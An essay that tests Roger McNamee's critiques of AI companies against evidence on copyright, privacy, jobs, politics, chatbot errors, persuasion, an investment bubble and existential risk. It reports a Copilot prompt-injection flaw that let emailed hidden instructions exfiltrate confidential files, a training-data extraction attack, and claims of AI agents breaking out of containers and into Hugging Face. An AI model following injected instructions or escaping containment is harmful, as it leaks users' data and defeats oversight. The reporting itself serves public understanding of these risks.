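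Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta the same week, but only because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models would hurt their sales. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. Four months earlier, a court had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had copied a competitor's legal summaries to build a research tool that did not use generative AI.

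European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used to train it.

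None of these rulings settles what companies may do with personal information. The United States has no general privacy law, so scraping people's public posts without their consent is often legal there. Italy's data protection authority, however, ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. McNamee's complaint about consent is stronger than his accusation of theft, because it holds even where scraping is legal.

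### Conversations and office documents

McNamee told Felicelli that the big companies had "reserved the right" to train AI on what people do in online apps, and concluded that they were training it on people's "most intimate stuff". A company may reserve a right without using it, but his conclusion was largely correct for chatbots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies of six leading American developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default.

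Most of them let people refuse. At the Senate hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn welcomed what she took to be a decision by OpenAI not to train on consumers' data. Altman later told Senator Richard Blumenthal that this applied to businesses sending data through OpenAI's programming interface, while ChatGPT users had to opt out. OpenAI still does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, while individuals must opt out in their settings. Anthropic used to exclude consumers' chats from training. In August 2025 it began asking consumers for permission, with the switch set to yes by default, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed.

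Stored conversations can also reach people the user never expected to read them. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote them were not involved in the dispute.

McNamee's claims about office software go well beyond the evidence. He said on the news programme Democracy Now! in December 2024 that AI companies were absorbing people's Google documents and emails (Truthout's *Big Tech Backs Trump to Cut Taxes, Deregulate Crypto and Replace Workers*). Six months later he told Duran that anyone using Microsoft's Office 365 or Google's equivalent must assume that some prompt would make an AI reveal their private information to a stranger "in whole form".

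Microsoft says it does not use business customers' documents, or their exchanges with its Copilot assistant, to train its general models. Google similarly promises not to train on businesses' data without their permission, and in November 2025 it denied training its Gemini models on people's Gmail. No public evidence shows that either company has broken these promises.

His fear about extraction has some basis, because models memorise some of their training data. Milad Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and printed passages from its training data, some with real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. But that method can recover a company's files only if somebody has trained the model on them.

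A more likely danger is that an assistant will leak private files it reads while doing its job. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow those instructions and send confidential material to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A promise not to train on documents would not prevent this kind of leak, so McNamee was right to worry about putting AI inside office software, even though he described the wrong mechanism.

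### Workers and the state

By December 2024 McNamee was more concerned with companies' power to control people's behaviour than with how much they knew about people. He told Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, that Silicon Valley wanted to replace workers with AI, replace the currency with crypto and avoid taxes on wealth. He cited an essay in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, traces the origins of computing to the control of labour, including on slave plantations. In his view the personal computer and the early internet gave people more power for a while, and AI is reversing that gain.

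As evidence, he said the enthusiasm for AI began when technology workers resisted returning to the office after the pandemic, and that the industry first tried to sell it to Hollywood during the 2023 strikes. The first is a coincidence in time, and the second is wrong because GitHub had been selling an AI assistant to programmers since June 2022. The outcome of the strikes also weakens his argument that ordinary people have no power except refusal. The writers' union won a contract under which studios can neither require writers to use AI nor count its output as a writer's work, and the actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves.

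There is better evidence that AI is displacing some workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study employment after ChatGPT's release. They found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. This supports McNamee's concern about jobs but is not evidence that employers adopted AI to control their staff.

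His political argument has held up better. Amazon, Meta and Altman each announced a $1 million donation for Donald Trump's inauguration, and Trump put the investor David Sacks in charge of AI and crypto policy. Elon Musk had spent about $250 million on the election. McNamee predicted that Trump and Musk would fall out, and they had by the time he spoke to Duran and the journalist Karen Hao in June 2025. But he admitted that in nine years of warning about technology companies he had never imagined anyone combining their power with the state's so quickly, and he feared the result might be irreversible.

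Hao described the alliance more precisely, comparing AI companies to the East India Company, which ruled much of India until the British Crown took over. In her view, the American government and the companies are using each other, and each hopes to end up in charge. Unlike McNamee's picture of a single combined power, her account explains why the partners might turn on each other.

The administration has since done much of what the industry wanted. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at Andreessen Horowitz have helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour strict rules.

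But the industry has lost some important fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. California and New York then passed safety laws for the largest developers. The Federal Trade Commission, under a chairman Trump had chosen, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. These actions were in addition to the lawsuits by eight state attorneys general.

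California has also acted on the data trade, which McNamee considers the root of the problem. Its Delete Act lets residents use a single request to tell every registered data broker to erase their information, and brokers had to start honouring these requests in August 2026. McNamee told Felicelli that the law was about 1 per cent of the solution. It doesn't cover what people type into a chatbot, because it applies to brokers and not to companies that people deal with directly.

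The clearest break between the US government and an AI company came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March. The dispute is strong evidence that technology companies and the government do not act as one. It is less reassuring about democracy, because the government punished a company for declining to help with surveillance, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

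### Refusing to use the products

In 2023 McNamee wanted a powerful regulator and a law limiting what companies could do with personal data. With Trump about to return to office, he told Goodman that refusing to use the industry's products was "the only option that we have" for at least four years. He said Americans had accepted surveillance and manipulation in exchange for convenience, and could choose to live with less of it. In June 2025 he and Hao told Duran's listeners that if everyone stopped using the products, the companies would have to change.

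McNamee has followed his own advice at some expense. He kept a private email server for his household and three colleagues, and refused to move to Office 365 even as Microsoft withdrew support for the old system. Few people could do the same. Refusing a product also cannot remove someone's writing from a model already trained on it, or stop an employer from using AI to decide whom to hire.

The boycott has so far failed to achieve its aim, since ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. Customers can still punish a particular company. When OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart. Switching from one AI company to another gives companies a reason to behave better than their rivals, but it does not reduce the industry's power.

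### Sanders and Schneier's version

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a more systematic comparison in 2024, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, on the blog Schneier on Security. They say AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. Unlike McNamee, they say all five can do good or harm, depending on who controls the technology.

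Their prediction about advertising was more careful than his. They said AI companies would face pressure to put advertisements in conversations, and worried that users would not be able to tell good recommendations from paid ones. ChatGPT now shows advertisements but, by OpenAI's account, keeps them out of its answers. That separation is worth defending, because people know how to ignore a labelled advertisement but would find it much harder to discount advice from something they trust.

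Chatbots can also be used for surveillance. People tell them about illnesses, money and marriages in full sentences, which reveal more than a list of pages they have liked. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports finding that more than 2,200 companies send data about each user to Facebook. OpenAI is not known to have a network on that scale, but it lets advertisers report when somebody buys something after seeing an advertisement, and such a network can start this way.

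There is also reason to doubt how much harm targeted advertising does. Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their online advertising by hundreds of millions of dollars and said their sales did not suffer. If targeted advertisements often fail to sell people things, the fear that they control minds is exaggerated, although technology companies still collect the data.

Virality is the feature of social media that chatbots most clearly lack. Facebook can spread a post to millions of people, while a chatbot answers one person at a time. Altman made this point to the Senate when he called ChatGPT a "single player experience". People can still share chatbot output on social media, so AI adds to social media's existing problem even though chatbots are designed differently.

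Chatbots also lock users in, but less than social media does. People can leave ChatGPT without persuading their friends to leave too, as the rush to Claude showed. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations is harder to give up, though. Sanders and Schneier warn that people who treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist may feel unable to leave, and they want rules that would let users take their data to a competitor.

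Monopoly is less certain. Social networks tend towards it because each new member makes the network more useful to the others, but this is much less true of chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and Chinese companies give away capable models. McNamee told Duran that the technology was a commodity. He thought the five big American companies building it were making essentially the same product, and suspected there was room for three of them at most. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and saw both benefits and dangers in that. Sanders and Schneier's remedies include antitrust enforcement and AI built by governments for public use. An example of the second is Apertus, an open model that Switzerland's public universities released in September 2025 and whose training data anyone can inspect.

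## False answers and the charge that AI is hype

In his April 2023 TIME essay, McNamee wrote that engineers could train AI on material by experts but mostly scrape the web because it is free. Many of the sites they scrape, he wrote, do not separate information from disinformation. In early 2024 he told Felicelli that ChatGPT's makers trained it to be plausible, which makes it a Magic 8 Ball that answers in complete sentences. He said users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one without looking it up, which "defeats the purpose".

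In 2023 he concluded from this that AI would flood public life with falsehoods. He later concluded that such an unreliable product could never earn back what it cost. Both conclusions depend on how often the models are wrong and whether anyone can reduce their errors.

### Where the errors come from

McNamee is right that LLMs make things up, but bad training data is only part of the reason. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model would do so even if its training data contained no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a newly trained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training often makes this worse, because most tests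 give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

Better data would therefore not solve the problem, though McNamee hoped in 2023 that it would. But the theory also counts against his claim in The Nerve that the error rate is "unfixable", because a model can learn to decline a question. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong 75 per cent of the time. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions and was wrong on 26 per cent. It also gave slightly fewer right answers, so its lower error rate came from declining more questions.

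### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The best evidence on news comes from a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found some kind of problem in 81 per cent of about 3,000 answers, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*, and a significant problem in 45 per cent (EBU, 2025).

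That figure includes faults other than false answers. Missing or misleading sources were the most common serious fault, at 31 per cent, while 20 per cent of answers had major errors of accuracy. The judges worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots were using, which may have made them strict about credit. Still, major errors in one answer out of five are a poor record for a news source.

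The same EBU and BBC research also found improvement. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen to 37 per cent, from 51 per cent in the BBC's own earlier test. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the opposite trend. It asked ten chatbots about false claims then circulating online, using neutral questions, leading questions and requests to write propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero.

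These results are compatible because NewsGuard chose questions designed to trick chatbots. The chatbots had also begun searching the web for information on recent events, and they repeated the false claims they found there. McNamee's point about low-quality content therefore applies to the web pages a chatbot retrieves before answering as well as to its training data.

Newer tests still find false or misleading answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, and some gave wrong answers even after the charity had published corrections. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) covers a report that chatbots abandoned correct statements about the climate when users objected. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but left out context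 in ways that supported conspiracy theories. Fact-checkers look for failures, so these tests don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use.

McNamee's claim that users can't spot the errors has some support. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it provides. McNamee told Duran that the technology works for experts in their own field, and that 95 per cent of use is by people who can't judge the results. He gave no source for the figure. He also mentioned more than 300 court cases with invented citations, but many of the people who filed them were lawyers, which undermines his exception for experts, because expertise helps only if they check the results.

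### Elections and persuasion

AI-made falsehoods have so far affected elections less than McNamee feared. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Sam Stockwell and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases in Britain's general election that year and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no evidence that any of them changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined political deepfakes from around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

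Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily. The same trick might affect the result of a close election, and nobody can count the fakes that went unnoticed.

Conversations with chatbots may sway voters more than fake videos do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a hundred-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for television advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposing voters by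 about ten points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes chatbots persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, contrary to the fear that Cambridge Analytica inspired. Packing the conversation with factual claims was more effective, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive version shifted people's views by about 16 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

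This is the strongest evidence for McNamee's fear, though the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, which a campaign can't make voters do. Chatbots can also persuade people to doubt falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Whether chatbots mislead voters will depend largely on what their owners tell them to do.

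### How his view of AI's promise moved

In April 2023 McNamee wrote that AI had "huge promise" but that its benefits fell far short of the industry's claims. By early 2024 he saw "no upside and almost infinite downside". That May, in remarks reposted in *If you believe that GenAI is real*, he said that generative AI might work but that the odds of disappointment were very high. In July he thought there was more evidence that LLMs were "a scam than the Next Big Thing", according to The Felder Report's *The AI Bubble Is Reaching A Tipping Point Part Deux* (2024).

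McNamee was harshest in the summer of 2025. In June he told Duran that LLM technology was worth little because "it doesn't do much". In July he went on CNBC and compared the industry to *The Sting*, a film about an elaborate swindle. The Felder Report's *The Big AI Con* quotes him as saying that technology companies had always exaggerated by 5, 10 or 15 per cent, but that AI's promoters had sold politicians, executives, journalists and investors something they couldn't possibly deliver.

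A con requires sellers who know their product is worthless, and McNamee offered no evidence of that. A month later, Sam Altman himself warned that some investors could get "burnt" (Nolan, 2025, *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*). In a survey Anthropic published in October 2026 as "The AI expectations gap", 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They seem to believe in the product, though they may be wrong about it.

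By October 2026 McNamee's view had softened. He wrote in The Nerve that LLMs could do "really cool things", that chatbots were often helpful, and that AI might one day be transformative. He now objected that LLMs "may be a dead end" and that the industry had spent too much on them to profit, however good its products were.

### What the models can do

The claim that the technology does little is false. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported the result in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open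 since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described them in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

AI has advanced in software too. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", OpenAI (November 2026) looked at research tasks that staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 per cent of them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

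The Felder Report had cited a July 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in support of McNamee's CNBC remarks. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with it, yet believed it had sped them up. The experiment was careful, but it tested the tools of early 2025. When METR tried to repeat it, many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI. In February 2026 METR said AI was probably now making programmers faster.

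McNamee argues that LLMs will always make errors because they are probabilistic. Those errors matter less when a computer can check the result. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and proof-checking software can discard the failures. No such software exists for a question about the news or a troubled teenager's request for advice, which is why the same technology can prove famous theorems and still misreport the news. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026).

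### Whether it can pay

Investors can lose heavily on a useful technology. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value after the dot-com crash, though online shopping later succeeded. McNamee wrote in the Guardian in September 2025 that the industry had invested $717 billion in three years, and that several companies each needed a monopoly to justify their share. A 10 per cent annual return on that sum would require about $72 billion a year in profit. By July 2026 he put the spending at $1.4 trillion, according to a post on X that IWB reproduced. The same rate of return would then require nearly twice the profit.

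OpenAI is nowhere near such profits. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026). That means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* summarises OpenAI's forecasts from mid-2025, which had that figure falling from $2.25 in 2024 to about $1.50 in 2026. Losses have grown even though revenue has beaten the same forecasts. Steady growth from $4 billion in 2024 to the $100 billion expected in 2028 would have meant revenue of about $20 billion for the whole of 2026.

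American Affairs compares AI companies with Uber, which also lost billions while its investors sought a stock market listing at a high valuation. McNamee similarly sees Anthropic's planned listing, which could value the company at more than $2 trillion, as a chance for existing investors to cash out. But Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, so heavy early losses don't prove that a business can never become profitable.

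McNamee also asks where to find business customers who pay more for AI than it costs to provide. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) argues that AI companies can no longer afford to sell below cost. National Memo's *Money Still Not There For Big AI Companies* (2026) points out that the large profits are going to chipmakers, which are far removed from the people who use the products. AI companies don't publish what each customer costs them, but if Anthropic went public it would have to issue audited accounts, which should help settle the question.

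The benefits to customers are real but uneven. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), a study of about 5,200 customer support workers, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent, with the largest gains among beginners. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers and found that those who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but their earnings and hours barely changed.

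About a quarter of US businesses used AI by December 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. If AI were transforming most firms, that share should be rising. But businesses took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors, so a slow start is weak evidence about the eventual gains.

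Slow gains are dangerous when companies have borrowed to build. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes this case better than McNamee does. He says in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that the big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and that more of this money now comes from debt. Many of the loans fall due within a few years, so AI could transform the economy in 2035 and still cause a crash in 2028. Wall Street was confident when Altman gave his warning but had grown uneasy by July 2026, according to Ruwitch and Summers's *Wall Street is growing increasingly uneasy at the AI investment bubble* (2026).

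McNamee's most precise forecast has not come true so far. In June 2025 he told Duran that there was too little room for all five big companies, so they would write off at least $200 billion "in the next year or two". He said two of the five would probably fail fairly quickly. Eighteen months later no company had announced a write-off near that size, spending had risen, and his own list of competitors had grown to seven. The forecast runs until June 2027, and large losses could still appear late, because companies spread the cost of chips over about five or six years and write them off early only when they accept that the chips won't earn it back. He also assumed that a company that loses the race loses everything it spent, but it could rent its data centres to the winners.

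### Existential risk

McNamee says the industry talked about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid blame for the harm it was already doing.

Other critics agree. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and concentrate power. In *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview with Farah (2026), Cory Doctorow argues that AI's dominance isn't inevitable. Scherer says that anyone who accepts that AI is about to transform the world ends up debating on the industry's terms. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned that AI could replace 97 million jobs, a number Sanders's staff got by asking ChatGPT.

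These critics are right that a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. But many of the people warning about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks (Galloway, 2026, *Oppenheimer, Inc*). Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, runs a non-profit, and in October 2026 he published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". In September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic after four months, although the company was about to list its shares, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

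Howell (2026), who shares McNamee's suspicions, admits in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* that companies planning trillion-dollar listings would not normally disparage their own product, and attributes their warnings to desperation. The warnings are also a poor way to escape blame, because a company that predicted a danger will find it harder to argue in a negligence case that nobody could have foreseen it.

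This shows that McNamee's account of motives doesn't fit many of the people who warn of the danger, though sincere people can still be wrong about it. People can also take the risk seriously without trusting the companies. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, wants people to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively, which is close to what McNamee wanted in 2023. The lawyer Matthew Butterick, who is suing several AI companies over copyright, rejects science-fiction stories of malicious machines. But Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, thinks a catastrophe caused by AI that fails to do what people intend is becoming more plausible, and says systems are already hacking their way out of their containers.

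McNamee's essay cites the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that the industry is negligent and perhaps criminal. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the same kind of event, but with more capable systems and more serious consequences.
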